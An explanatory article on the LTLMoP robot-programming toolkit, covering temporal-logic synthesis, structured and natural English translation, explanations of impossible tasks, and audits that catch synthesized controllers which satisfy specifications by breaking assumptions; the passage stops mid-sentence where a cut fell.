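# Hadas Kress-Gazit's LTLMoP toolkit and the translation of English into robot specifications

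## What is LTLMoP, and what does it guarantee?

LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning) is an open-source toolkit for programming robots. The user draws a map, lists what the robot can sense and do, and describes its task in a restricted form of English. The software translates the sentences into temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things change over time. It then searches for a controller, the program that drives the robot, and produces one only if it provably satisfies the resulting formula.

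The toolkit comes from the group of Hadas Kress-Gazit, a professor at Cornell University. She worked in hardware verification at IBM, a field in which engineers prove properties of a chip design before it is manufactured, and took her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2008. Most people who know what a robot should do don't know logic, but the methods that can check a robot's behaviour against its task need the task as a formula. Kress-Gazit set out to solve this problem. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, which sets out the method in full, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) admitted that writing such formulas takes experience "and is not always intuitive".

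### Propositions and operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a robot's run as an endless sequence of steps. A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each step. The controller determines the propositions that describe the robot ("the robot is in room 1", "the camera is on"), while the surroundings determine those that stand for sensor readings ("the robot sees a person"). LTL joins propositions with connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ⇒ for "if … then", ⇔ for "exactly when") and adds operators that relate what is true at different steps. In the examples below, r5 stands for "the robot is in room 5", and so on.

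| Formula | True when | Robot example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ○p | p holds at the next step | ○r2: the robot is in room 2 at the next step |
| □p | p holds at every step | □¬r7: the robot never enters corridor 7 |
| ◇p | p holds now or at some later step | ◇r5: the robot gets to room 5 sooner or later |
| □◇p | p holds again and again, without end | □◇r1: the robot keeps coming back to room 1 |

A safety requirement is a condition that must hold at every step, such as staying out of corridor 7. A liveness requirement is a goal that the robot must meet again and again, such as returning to room 1 (□◇r1). A robot can satisfy many safety requirements by never moving, so liveness requirements are usually what make it move. They set no deadline, so a robot that returned to room 1 once a year forever would still meet this requirement.

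### The form of a specification

A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must do and of what its writer assumes about the surroundings. Synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a specification, or the finding that there is none. For unrestricted LTL the cost of synthesis grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula, which rules out most practical tasks. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore used a fragment known as GR(1), for "generalized reactivity", in which every specification has the form

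φe ⇒ φs

Here φe holds the environment assumptions and φs holds the robot's requirements. Each has an initial part, which is a plain formula about the first step, a safety part, which is a set of □ formulas, and a goal part, which is a set of □◇ formulas. The environment's safety formulas limit the next sensor readings, given the current readings and what the robot is doing. The robot's safety formulas limit its next region and actions, and they may also refer to the next sensor readings, because the robot senses before it acts.

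The fragment cannot express some specifications, such as "At some point, settle in the kitchen and stay there for good", which has the form ◇□ rather than □◇. Kress-Gazit and colleagues considered this a small loss because, based on their own experience rather than a measurement, they could put most of the specifications they had come across into the required form.

The formula φe → φs is true whenever φe is false. So if the environment breaks φe, the formula holds whatever the robot does, and the guarantee lapses. The 2009 paper also notes that the robot can satisfy the formula by keeping the environment from reaching its assumed goals. Suppose φe assumes that a door opens again and again, and φs requires deliveries through it. If the specification also allows the robot to park where it blocks the door, the robot can meet the specification by parking there forever and delivering nothing.

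### Hide and Seek

A small game illustrates how the method works. It is similar to the search task that Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas used to introduce the method in *Where's Waldo?* (2007). Four regions form a ring, with regions 1 and 3 each bordering regions 2 and 4. The robot has one sensor, *mika*, which is true when the robot sees a player called Mika, and one action, *beep*. It starts in region 1 and looks for Mika in regions 2 and 4. When it sees Mika, it stays where it is and beeps. If Mika leaves, it stops beeping and resumes searching.

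| Part | Environment assumptions (φe) | Robot requirements (φs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | ¬mika | r1 ∧ ¬beep |
| Safety | □((¬r2 ∧ ¬r4) ⇒ (○mika ⇔ mika)) | □(r1 ⇒ (○r1 ∨ ○r2 ∨ ○r4)), and likewise for regions 2, 3 and 4; exactly one region at a time; □(○mika ⇒ (same region ∧ ○beep)); □(¬○mika ⇒ ¬○beep) |
| Goals | none | □◇(r2 ∨ mika) ∧ □◇(r4 ∨ mika) |

The one substantial assumption is that the sensor reading can change only while the robot is in region 2 or 4, since Mika hides nowhere else. The formula φe does not require Mika to be playing. The "or" in each of the robot's goals lets the search stop. For example, the robot must keep visiting region 2 unless it sees Mika.

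### From the map to a moving robot

The user first divides the map into convex polygonal regions. The software can derive the geometric requirements from this map, including which regions border each other. The rest of the formula comes from the user's sentences, and each permitted sentence form has one fixed translation into LTL.

Synthesis then treats the formula as a game between the robot and its environment. In each round, the environment moves first, choosing any sensor readings that φe allows, and the robot responds with a region and a set of actions that φs allows. The robot wins if it meets its goals again and again forever, or if the environment fails to meet its own. An algorithm that Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published in 2006 determines whether the robot can win whatever the environment does. If it can, the algorithm outputs the winning strategy as an automaton,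 a finite set of states with arrows between them. Each state is labeled with a region and the actions that are on, and each arrow is labeled with the sensor readings under which the robot takes it.

One possible run of Hide and Seek looks like this:

| Step | Sees Mika | Region | Beep | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no | 1 | off | starting position |
| 1 | no | 2 | off | goes to the first hiding place |
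| 2 | no | 3 | off | no Mika in 2, so it heads for 4 |
| 3 | no | 4 | off | reaches the second hiding place |
| 4 | yes | 4 | on | sees Mika, stays and beeps |
| 5 | no | 1 | off | Mika has gone, so it heads for 2 again |

At step 2 the robot could also have gone back through region 1. Several automata can satisfy the same formula, and the 2009 version picks routes that reach the goals in the fewest transitions.

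No automaton exists when the environment can win. Some specifications are unsatisfiable, meaning that the robot could not fulfil them however the environment behaved. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example "Go to region 1 and never leave region 4". Other specifications are unrealizable, meaning that the robot could fulfil them under some permitted behaviours of the environment but not all. The same paper describes an unrealizable specification that the researchers wrote by mistake, with ten rules for a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions using a bone, a trail of yarn and a flute. One rule required the robot to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse. Another required it to herd any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat at once. If a dog and a cat appeared together, the robot could not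 obey all three. Synthesis failed, so the researchers added an exception for dogs to the cat rule. An ordinary program with that flaw might have run well until the two animals appeared together.

The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of states, O(n³), where a state is one allowed combination of true and false propositions. This is far better than doubly exponential time, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. Hide and Seek has six propositions, which give 64 combinations, but only 16 are allowed because the robot can be in only one region at a time. On an ordinary desktop computer in 2009, generating an automaton with a few hundred states took a few seconds, and generating one with 50,000 states took about an hour.

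To move the robot across a real floor, the system has a small motion controller for each move between neighbouring regions, which drives the robot from any point in the first region into the second without touching a third. Kress-Gazit and colleagues took these controllers from earlier work by David Conner, Alfred Rizzi and Howie Choset. The method maps the polygonal region onto a disk, solves Laplace's equation there and maps the solution back. This gives a kind of surface that slopes down towards the exit, and the robot follows the slope. The automaton chooses the region and the motion controller drives the robot there. Together they form a hybrid controller.

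The 2007 version read its sensors only when the robot entered a region. The 2009 version reads them continuously, so the robot can change course halfway across a room. A step in the logic can still span a stretch of real time, though, so the robot can satisfy the formula and yet respond late. When Mika disappears at step 5, for example, the robot may keep beeping until it crosses into region 1, because the automaton changes state at the border.

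### The toolkit

Finucane, Jing and Kress-Gazit presented the software in *LTLMoP* (2010) at a conference in Taipei, three years after the Waldo paper. The project page describes it as a collection of Python applications for designing, testing and running such controllers. According to the documentation, the user draws the map in a region editor and writes the task in a specification editor. A translator turns the English into LTL, and a pre-processor prepares the formula for JTLV, the outside library that does the synthesis. An executor then runs the automaton while a separate window shows the experiment's progress.

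Modules called handlers connect the executor to the robot. A pose handler supplies the robot's position, a motion control handler computes which way to go, a drive handler converts that direction into commands suited to the robot's wheels, and others deal with particular machines. A researcher can run the same automaton on a simulated robot and a real one by swapping handlers.

A conference video, *Provably-correct robot control with LTLMoP, OMPL and ROS* (2013), paired the toolkit with OMPL, a library of motion planners, and the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software. According to the abstract, the controller guarantees that "the robot will complete its task, if the task is feasible", and users get feedback when it cannot. This wording is looser than the theorem because it omits the environment assumptions.

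Development of LTLMoP seems to have stopped in the mid-2010s. The documentation's copyright line ends in 2014, and in 2024 the LTLMoP organisation's page on the code-hosting site GitHub listed only one repository, for the project's website, last updated on 13 August 2015. The code is stored separately, in VerifiableRobotics' *LTLMoP*, and may have changed after those dates. One public copy, *LTLMoP*, holds 1,471 recorded changes and is licensed under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, so the software remains free to use and modify.

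The method has lasted better. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), a survey from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, still presents GR(1) as a useful way to limit the computation synthesis requires, and cites LTLMoP as its example of structured English input. Much of the newer work it covers addresses things the 2009 method left out. Signal temporal logic handles continuous quantities and real deadlines, and probabilistic logics handle noisy sensors. Researchers also increasingly use large language models to turn ordinary language into formulas, in some cases with guarantees about the translation. Even so, Tumova and colleagues conclude that uncertainty, inaccurate models and the amount of computation required still limit formal synthesis outside the laboratory.

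### What the guarantee leaves out

The controller is guaranteed to meet the specification in every environment that satisfies the assumptions φe, even an adversarial one. But the proof covers only propositions such as *mika*, not whether the camera detects Mika correctly. The 2009 method assumes that sensors give yes-or-no readings and are never wrong. If the camera mistakes a coat for Mika, the robot will stand and beep at the coat while still satisfying every formula.

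The assumptions can also be false. Someone may carry the robot into another room, or Mika may hide in region 3. Kress-Gazit and colleagues expected that in most such cases the automaton would have no valid transition left and the robot would halt, which is at least visible. A broken goal assumption may give no sign at all, because no one can ever be sure that something due "again and again" has stopped happening.

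The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the writer intended but left out of the specification. The Hide and Seek specification, for example, keeps the robot beeping for as long as Mika is in view. If the writer wanted only one beep, synthesis would still produce a controller proven to satisfy the specification and report no problem, because it uses only the formula.

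## How does structured English become temporal logic, and how can an accepted specification still be wrong?

LTLMoP accepts only sentences from a small grammar called structured English. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas set it out in *Translating Structured English to Robot Controllers* (2008) and gave two reasons for not accepting English in general. Ordinary English is ambiguous, whereas each permitted sentence has exactly one formula. The restriction also keeps users within what the robot can do, because sentences can refer only to the regions, sensors and actions in the robot's list of propositions. The drawback is that some permitted sentences look like ordinary English but don't have the meaning a user would expect.

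### The sentence forms

These are the main forms, with r for any region.

| Sentence | Formula | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to r (or: Visit r) | □◇r | the robot returns to r again and again |
| Always not r | □¬r | the robot is never in r |
| If you are sensing mika then do beep | □(○mika ⇒ ○beep) | whenever it sees Mika, it beeps |
| Go to r unless you are sensing mika | □◇(r ∨ mika) | seeing Mika counts as a visit to r |
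| Go to r and stay there | □◇r ∧ □(r ⇒ ○r) | the robot reaches r and never leaves |

The tense of a verb determines where the "next" operator goes. A safety formula in this fragment can compare only two steps, the current one and the next. The grammar assigns the past tense to the current step and the present tense to the next, so "you were in r2" becomes r2 and "you are in r2" becomes ○r2. Commands also refer to the next step, so "do beep" becomes ○beep. These tenses make more sense at the moment the robot decides what to do, when the step it is leaving is already past and the one it is choosing is about to be the present.

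In Visit and Beep, one of the 2008 paper's examples, eight sentences direct a robot to move around a map of 24 regions and beep depending on where it is. The tense of the verb affects when it beeps. "Do beep if and only if you are in r9" becomes □(○beep ⇔ ○r9), and the robot beeps as soon as it enters region 9. With "were" in place of "are", the formula is □(○beep ⇔ r9), and every beep comes one step late. A robot that passed straight through region 9 would be silent there and beep in the next region.

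The user doesn't have to describe movement, because the software derives the movement formulas from the map. A map of 24 regions produces 24 adjacency formulas, three times the number of sentences in Visit and Beep.

The Hide and Seek game also comes to eight sentences:

| Sentence | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Environment starts with false | ¬mika |
| If you were not in r2 and you were not in r4 and you did not sense mika then always not mika | □((¬r2 ∧ ¬r4 ∧ ¬mika) ⇒ ○¬mika) |
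| If you were not in r2 and you were not in r4 and you sensed mika then always mika | □((¬r2 ∧ ¬r4 ∧ mika) ⇒ ○mika) |
| Robot starts in r1 with false | r1 ∧ ¬beep |
| If you are sensing mika then stay there | □(○mika ⇒ same region) |
| Do beep if and only if you are sensing mika | □(○beep ⇔ ○mika) |
| Go to r2 unless you are sensing mika | □◇(r2 ∨ mika) |
| Go to r4 unless you are sensing mika | □◇(r4 ∨ mika) |

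The first three sentences are environment assumptions and the other five are robot requirements. Two sentences, one for each value of the sensor reading, state that the reading can't change outside the hiding places. The beep sentence needs "if and only if" because a plain "if" would let the robot beep constantly.

The last two sentences require less than they appear to. "Go to r2 unless you are sensing mika" becomes □◇(r2 ∨ mika), which is logically equivalent to □◇r2 ∨ □◇mika, because if one or the other of two things happens infinitely often, at least one of them must itself happen infinitely often. A robot that keeps finding Mika in region 4 therefore never has to look in region 2 again, though most people would read the sentence as an order to head for region 2 whenever Mika is out of sight.

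### "Go to", "were" and memory

"Go to" causes the most obvious trouble. To most people it means one trip, and in LTLMoP it means trips without end. A user who wants the robot to drop by the office and then settle in the kitchen might write "Go to office" and "Go to kitchen and stay there". The second sentence forbids the robot from ever leaving the kitchen once it arrives, while the first requires it to be in the office again and again. No robot can do both, so synthesis fails. (SLURP, the later component for ordinary English, reads "go to" differently.)

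"Stay there" is also stricter than it sounds. The formula □(r ⇒ ○r) applies from the first moment the robot is in the kitchen (r), so the robot can't pass through on its way somewhere else. If the only route to the office runs through the kitchen, the robot can't go to the office even once before staying in the kitchen.

"Were" misleads in the other direction. "If you were in the office" sounds as if it covers any earlier visit, but it covers only the current step, the one the robot is about to leave. To make the robot remember anything older, the user has to invent a proposition and write rules that keep it up to date. For the office errand, a proposition *done* would work:

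- "Do done if and only if you activated done or you are in office" gives □(○done ⇔ (done ∨ ○office)). Once *done* is true, it stays true.
- The goal then becomes □◇(done ∧ kitchen), and the rule for staying becomes □((done ∧ kitchen) ⇒ ○kitchen).

Now the robot can cross the kitchen freely until it has been to the office. But a one-line instruction has become several lines that keep track of state, and the user has to think like a programmer to write them. Search and Rescue II, a larger example in the 2008 paper, takes 14 sentences, four of which only define when the robot is carrying someone.

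This also happens without LTLMoP's English. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) wrote formulas directly for a small robot that moves cargo between stations, and they needed four rules to define one remembered fact. Their proposition *loaded* starts false, becomes true after a lift command, becomes false after a drop command and otherwise keeps its value. Because these rules track commands, *loaded* would stay true if the cargo slid off the fork.

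In a later version, the lift motor signaled when it had finished, and each signal flipped the value of *loaded*. The formulas allowed the motor to signal twice in a row, which set *loaded* and immediately cleared it. That mistake made synthesis fail, so the researchers at least knew something was wrong. To find the mistake, they had to trace by hand through a 3,735-state strategy for the environment.

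### Why successful synthesis doesn't show that the specification is right

*Correct high-level robot control from structured English* (2012) is a video of a humanoid robot working in a mock grocery store. The abstract's guarantee is only that the controller satisfies the "task specification written by the user". The user may still have written the wrong specification, and synthesis makes that harder to check.

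Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, explain why an accepted specification can still be wrong. When engineers build a system by hand and verify it against a specification, they have two independent descriptions of the same behaviour. If the two disagree, someone looks at the offending run and decides which is wrong, so verification exposes errors in the specification as well as in the system. Synthesis derives the system from the specification, so the two always agree, and comparing them cannot expose errors in the specification.

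An impossible requirement can accidentally become satisfiable if the software stores numbers in too few bits. Ehlers and Raman give the example □(a + b < 7), where the environment picks a, the controller picks b, and both range from 0 to 7. When a is 7, no choice of b satisfies the requirement. But if the software stores the sum in three bits, 8 wraps round to 0, so the controller can pick b = 1 and pass the check. Synthesis then succeeds, but the resulting controller is useless because the actual sum is still 8.

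Ehlers and Raman built automatic checks into Slugs, a synthesis tool they made available through LTLMoP's GitHub page. One of the simplest removes an environment assumption and tries synthesis again. If synthesis still succeeds, the assumption was unnecessary, which often means that the robot requirement it was supposed to support is badly written. They acknowledge that no such check can detect that an engineer has misunderstood what the system is for.

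Repairing a specification automatically has the same weakness. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014) presents a method that suggests additions to an unrealizable specification until synthesis succeeds, but according to the paper, the results "may fail to capture the original intent of the mission".

### When the robot wins because an assumption fails

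Like the delivery robot that parks in front of the door, a controller can escape its goals by making an assumption false, and the synthesis algorithm has no reason to avoid this. Maoz and Ringert ran into the problem on a real robot, with two assumptions that both look harmless:

- While the forklift is stopped, its station sensor doesn't change.
- If the forklift drives forward, it will eventually leave the station.

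Synthesis succeeded, but in some runs the forklift stopped permanently. It would drive forward at a station, and if it was still there one step later, it would stop and never move again. While it stood still, the sensor reading could not change, so the forklift never left the station as the second assumption said it would. By violating that assumption, the forklift could satisfy the specification without making any more deliveries.

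Maoz and Ringert found the cause because their tool labelled each transition with its purpose, and one possible purpose was preventing the environment from meeting an assumption. That controller had 80 states, while their two finished controllers had 3,412 and 2,888, too many to inspect by hand.

Other assumptions failed even though the controller did nothing to violate them. One early version assumed that after the forklift turned, the way ahead would be clear at the next step. The researchers inspected the controller and approved it. On the real floor, the forklift turned in a corner, faced the other wall and stopped. A weaker assumption, that turning *eventually* leads to a clear path, didn't fix the problem. The forklift turned once and then waited, because the formula implied that the wall would eventually disappear. The final version assumes a clear path only if the forklift doesn't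 stop or drive forward in the meantime.

Sensor noise caused the worst failure. The specification assumed at most two low obstacles between stations, but an unsteady distance reading made obstacles seem to appear and disappear, which broke the assumption. The forklift then kept driving forward and no longer stopped for obstacles. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had expected that a broken assumption would usually leave the robot with no valid move and make it halt, but the forklift shows that this can't be relied on. Researchers are still working on the problem. *INPROVF* (2025), for example, uses large language models to repair controllers whose assumptions have failed.

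### Auditing what synthesis produces

The most thorough study of such failures is *Realizability Is Not Enough* (September 2026). Conner, Luzier and colleagues built a pipeline that writes GR(1) specifications, synthesizes controllers and checks them before a robot can run them. David Conner had earlier developed the motion controllers that the 2009 method used.

Their pipeline takes a file rather than English. In it, the user lists the robot's capabilities, such as moving, grabbing and placing, along with the conditions for each and what must happen if it fails. The software generates the formula from this file. At each step the controller activates one capability, which then returns either completion or failure. The controller runs on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System.

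If the environment may report failure every time the robot uses a capability, no controller can guarantee finishing the task, so the writer has to add something about failures to the specification. Conner and colleagues compared two ways of doing this.

The more natural way is an assumption that attempts eventually succeed. Let *move* be true when the robot tries to move and *moved* when the attempt completes. The assumption is then

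□◇(move ⇒ ○moved)

Synthesis failed with this assumption in a simulated task where the robot had to bring butter and bread to a dining table. After each failed move, the robot had to spend a step logging the failure. During that step *move* was false, which made the implication true. The environment could therefore block every move and still satisfy the assumption.

The obvious repair is a memory proposition. Let *pending* become true when the robot first tries to move and stay true until a move completes. The assumption becomes

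□◇(pending ⇒ ○moved)

and the logging steps no longer satisfy it. Synthesis now succeeded, and every one of the resulting controllers was defective.

After a failed move, the controller can stop trying. *Pending* then stays true forever, because a capability reports an outcome only after the controller activates it. The controller's own inaction makes the assumption false, so the controller no longer has to deliver anything. In one example, it entered a three-state loop in which it repeatedly tried to put an item down and never moved again. It still met its safety requirements, since a broken liveness assumption releases the controller only from its goals.

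Conner and colleagues first noticed this when they inspected an early controller by hand, and they then wrote an auditor to detect it automatically. The auditor searches the controller as a graph, visiting every reachable state. It checks for dead ends, outcomes that don't match the capability just activated, and loops from which no path leads to the goal. If it finds any of these, the pipeline won't build a runnable controller.

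For the delivery task, the researchers tried two ways of encoding the capabilities and 22 orderings of the variables, because the ordering can affect which valid controller the synthesizer returns. The auditor found traps in all 44 controllers. It found the same kind of trap after the researchers added doors to the simulated building, and in a specification for a quadcopter. For one encoding of the quadcopter task, the synthesizer took 9.4 hours to establish that the specification was realizable, and the auditor then rejected the controller.

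The synthesis itself did not reveal the defect. In the delivery task, the specifications that led to traps took somewhat longer to solve than sound ones, but their peak memory use was within 6% of that of the sound ones, and the output looked normal. The researchers tried to fix the problem by adding a goal that the robot keep retrying any pending capability, but the resulting controller had the same states and transitions, including the trap. With the assumption broken, the controller had to meet neither the new goal nor the old one.

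A different check can give a warning before synthesis. It replaces the robot's goals with one that is impossible to meet and tests whether the robot can still win. If it can, it must be winning by breaking an assumption. Conner and colleagues used an algorithm by Maoz and Ringert for this, and it flagged every specification that led to a trap, but also several that led to sound controllers. Some of the warnings about sound controllers came from an assumption, written about the current step, that the robot never carries two items at once. When the researchers rewrote the assumption to refer to the next step, those warnings disappeared and the controllers stayed the same. The pipeline therefore reports these warnings but doesn't stop because of them.

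The approach that Conner and colleagues recommend puts the allowance for failure into the robot's own goal:

□◇(finished ∨ some capability has just failed)

This adds no assumption about retries that the controller could break. Every controller they built this way passed the audit, and without the memory proposition the approach produced runnable controllers in all six of their comparisons. However, the controller is guaranteed to reach its goal only if the number of failures is finite. A robot whose attempts keep failing satisfies the formula even though it never finishes.

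Passing the audit doesn't guarantee success. The auditor checks that a path to the goal exists from every reachable state, but the controller might circle forever without taking it. The designer also has to specify the goal for the auditor and can get it wrong. For the quadcopter, the goal was "finished or failed", so a controller that always aborted the mission could pass. The team flew the real quadcopter more than a dozen times with controllers of the recommended kind. When the quadcopter briefly lost track of its position, the controller logged the failure and landed it, as intended. The team didn't systematically record how many flights succeeded, so the flights show that the recovery sequence can work on hardware, but not how reliably.

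## How does the system handle ordinary English and tasks it cannot carry out?

Users of structured English have to know that "go to" means to visit a place again and again, forever, and that the robot remembers nothing unless they write rules that make it remember. The Situated Language Understanding Robot Platform (SLURP) lets LTLMoP accept ordinary English instead. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents an early version, and *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) describes a fuller one. Both versions also explain in English why a robot can't carry out a task.

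### From a sentence to formulas

SLURP translates "Go to the hallway" in four stages:

1. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and a parser arranges the words in a tree, with "to the hallway" attached to the verb "go".
2. English commands leave out their subject, so another program adds a placeholder for it. The command then has the same structure as a statement like "A patient is in r1", and the later stages can treat the two alike.
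3. SLURP looks up the verb in VerbNet, a large database that groups verbs by meaning and lists the roles that go with each group. Here the agent is the robot and the location is the hallway.
4. A template for this type of command turns the roles into formulas.

The researchers don't have to list every synonym, because VerbNet puts "carry", "lug" and "haul" in the same group. If a sentence fits several patterns of roles, SLURP picks the pattern that uses the most roles. In "Carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms", for example, it keeps the kitchen as the source.

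The tagger and parser are general-purpose programs, so a new kind of robot needs new verbs and templates but no new grammar. Simple actions are easy to add. For a bomb-disposal game, the researchers added "defuse" to VerbNet and linked it to an action. "Carry" is harder because someone who knows LTL has to write the rules for when the robot picks things up and puts them down, though only once rather than for every task.

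For "Go to the hallway", SLURP produces three formulas:

- ¬visited
- □(○visited ⇔ (visited ∨ ○hallway))
- □◇visited

Here *visited* is a memory proposition, like *done* in the office errand, and it becomes permanently true when the robot enters the hallway. A single visit therefore satisfies □◇visited, so "go to" now means "visit at least once". The formula ◇hallway would be simpler, but GR(1) doesn't allow it as a goal. A user who wants the robot to keep visiting the hallway can write "Patrol the hallway", which becomes □◇hallway.

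The formulas still leave some of the robot's behavior unspecified. "Go to the office" and "Go to the kitchen" set no order, so the robot may visit the kitchen first even if the user meant the office to come first. After it has visited both, the commands no longer restrict where it goes.

"Don't go to the hallway" becomes the safety requirement □¬hallway. Negating the translation of "Go to the hallway" would not work, because that translation has three parts and its negation is true if any one of them is false. The robot could satisfy it by entering the hallway and failing to set *visited*. Negating a patrol, □◇hallway, also fails because the result, ◇□¬hallway, allows any number of visits as long as they eventually stop.

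SLURP avoids these problems by translating every negative command as a safety requirement. "If you see an intruder, activate your camera" becomes □(○intruder ⇒ ○camera). If the user writes "do not activate" instead, only the second half changes, giving □(○intruder ⇒ ¬○camera).

### The generation tree

SLURP records each translation in a generation tree. The user's sentence is the root, the formulas are the leaves, and SLURP generates short phrases to connect them. For "Go to the lounge", the phrase "Visit 'lounge'" leads to the goal and the memory rule. "Go to all patient rooms" has a separate branch for each room.

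The software can explain a formula in English by following the tree from the formula back to the sentence. This also lets the robot answer "What are you doing?" during a run. Synthesis labels each state of the automaton with the goal the robot is pursuing there, and the software looks up the phrase for that goal. A typical reply is "I'm currently trying to 'visit kitchen'." The phrase comes from SLURP's translation, so a user who wanted the robot to patrol the kitchen may notice the mistake.

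The robot's reply gives its goal but not the reason for its route. In one example from Lignos and colleagues, the robot takes a long route to the kitchen because the user has banned it from the dining room, but its answer doesn't mention the ban.

### Why a task is impossible

The tree is most useful when synthesis fails. Kress-Gazit's 2008 tool reported only that a task was unrealizable, and the user had to work out why. *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2013) added an algorithm to LTLMoP that looks for the cause.

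A specification is unsatisfiable if it is impossible in every environment and unrealizable if it is impossible in only some. Either kind can fail through deadlock or livelock. In deadlock, the robot reaches a state from which no move satisfies its safety requirements. In livelock, it can keep moving forever but never reach one of its goals.

| | Deadlock | Livelock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsatisfiable | "Start in the kitchen" and "Avoid the kitchen" | "Don't go to the kitchen" and "Visit the kitchen" |
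| Unrealizable | If the robot sees a person, it must stay where it is and must not be in room 5. A person appears while it is in room 5. | The robot can reach its goal only through room 5, which it must not enter if it sees a person. It sees a person all the time. |

The 2013 algorithm could identify the unreachable goal in a livelock, but it highlighted all the safety requirements as the possible cause. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) narrowed the cause to an unsynthesizable core, a part of the robot's requirements that is enough to make synthesis fail, but would no longer be if the user removed anything from it. For example, if the robot must stay out of the kitchen, visit the kitchen and keep its camera on, the core contains only the two kitchen requirements.

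A specification can have several cores, and the method doesn't necessarily find the smallest, so a user who fixes one conflict may run into another. The method also treats the environment assumptions as correct, so if the user's mistake was to leave out an assumption, the core will still list only robot requirements.

### How the software finds a core

One method uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values makes a formula true. SAT solvers can't handle □ or ◇, so the software writes out the requirements for a limited number of steps, with a separate copy of each proposition for each step. "Start in the kitchen", "Avoid the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera" then include

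kitchen₀ ∧ ¬kitchen₀ ∧ camera₁

where the small numbers are steps. No values make this true, and the solver returns the part that conflicts, kitchen₀ ∧ ¬kitchen₀. The software keeps a record of which sentence each part came from, so it can show the user the first two sentences and leave out the third.

To explain a deadlock, the software adds steps until no legal run is left, which is bound to happen eventually. For a livelock, it has to fix the number of steps in advance and require the robot to be at its goal on the last one. If the number is too small, the answer is useless. In the room 5 example, the robot couldn't reach its goal within eight steps even if there were no people, so the core contains only facts about the map unless the software uses at least nine steps, when it includes the rule about people. Raman and Kress-Gazit had no efficient way to find the right number and used 15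 for most of their examples.

Unrealizable specifications need an extra step, because the solver could otherwise choose sensor readings that let the robot succeed. The software first computes a counterstrategy, a plan by which the environment defeats the robot, and fixes the sensor readings to match it. For livelock, this works only if the same readings defeat the robot whatever it does. It doesn't work if the readings must depend on the robot's movements, as when the environment has to close whichever of two doors the robot approaches.

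The other method needs neither a step limit nor fixed readings. The software removes safety requirements one at a time and tests whether synthesis is possible after each removal. It leaves the requirement out if synthesis still fails and puts it back if synthesis succeeds. After one pass through the list, the remaining requirements form a minimal core, although a different order might have produced a different one. This method is guaranteed to work but can be slow, because it needs a test for every safety requirement.

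### The hospital robot

Lignos and colleagues tried the explanations on a robot assistant in a small simulated hospital. One specification had four sentences, paraphrased here:

1. Keep your camera off in restricted areas.
2. Avoid the lounge.
3. Start in hall_c.
4. Keep your camera on at all times.

Every area except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen is restricted. The first and last sentences clearly conflict, but those two alone don't make the task impossible, because the robot could sit in the closet with its camera on.

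The core includes the robot's starting place because the robot cannot reach the closet from there in one step. The robot starts in hall_c and must have its camera on at the next step, when it can be in hall_c, hall_n, hall_w or the lounge. It cannot legally turn the camera on in the three halls, which are restricted, and "Avoid the lounge" rules out the lounge. The robot therefore has no legal first move, which is a deadlock.

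The first sentence produces a rule for each restricted area, but the explanation lists only the rules for the three halls. The other rules make no difference, because the robot can't reach the areas they cover in one step.

The core doesn't identify which sentence the user should change. Dropping any one of the four would make the task possible, but with very different results. Without the first sentence, for example, synthesis would produce a controller that could film in patients' rooms and would still provably satisfy the rest of the specification.

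In another example, the robot starts in the closet and has to carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms without entering any public room, but it needs to cross hall_c, which is public. This is a livelock, since the robot can obey the ban forever but never deliver all the meals. The software analyses one goal at a time, and here its explanation covers only why the robot can't deliver to room r1.

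### A game against the environment

Unrealizable tasks are harder to explain because the failure depends on what the environment does. For example, a robot can obey both "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" as long as the user stays out of the kitchen. But "Follow me" requires the robot to go to any room the user visits, so if the user enters the kitchen, the robot cannot obey both commands.

LTLMoP demonstrates this with a game in which the user plays the robot and the software plays the environment by following the counterstrategy. At each step, the screen shows the current goal and the state of the environment, and the player chooses the robot's location and actions. In this example, the software puts the person in the kitchen, and the player tries to follow. The first version of the game only blocked illegal moves. The later version finds the core of the conflict for that move and shows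 the player that "Avoid the kitchen" forbids it.

The user could remove the ban or add an assumption that the person will never enter the kitchen. Either change makes synthesis succeed, but if the user adds the assumption, the guarantee ends as soon as the person enters the kitchen.

Lignos and colleagues demonstrated these explanations on examples. Their study of 14 users tested how well SLURP interpreted commands, not whether the explanations help people correct a specification. The explanations cover only logical conflicts, not tasks that fail because of how the robot moves. They appear only when synthesis fails, so they would not have revealed the traps that Conner and colleagues found in successfully synthesized controllers.

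### Robots that ask for assumptions

*Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that suggests the missing assumption and asks the user to confirm it. The team, from Cornell and the University of Rochester, used a two-armed research robot called Baxter to sort and stack coloured cubes. SLURP relies on people to specify in advance how words relate to the robot's abilities, but the 2017 system learned from annotated examples how to link words to objects, places, sensors and actions, which is called grounding.

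Suppose the user says, "Pick up the blue cube with your right hand." The resulting formulas allow the robot to pick up the cube only if it sees it and its right gripper is empty. If the specification is unrealizable, the system goes through these steps:

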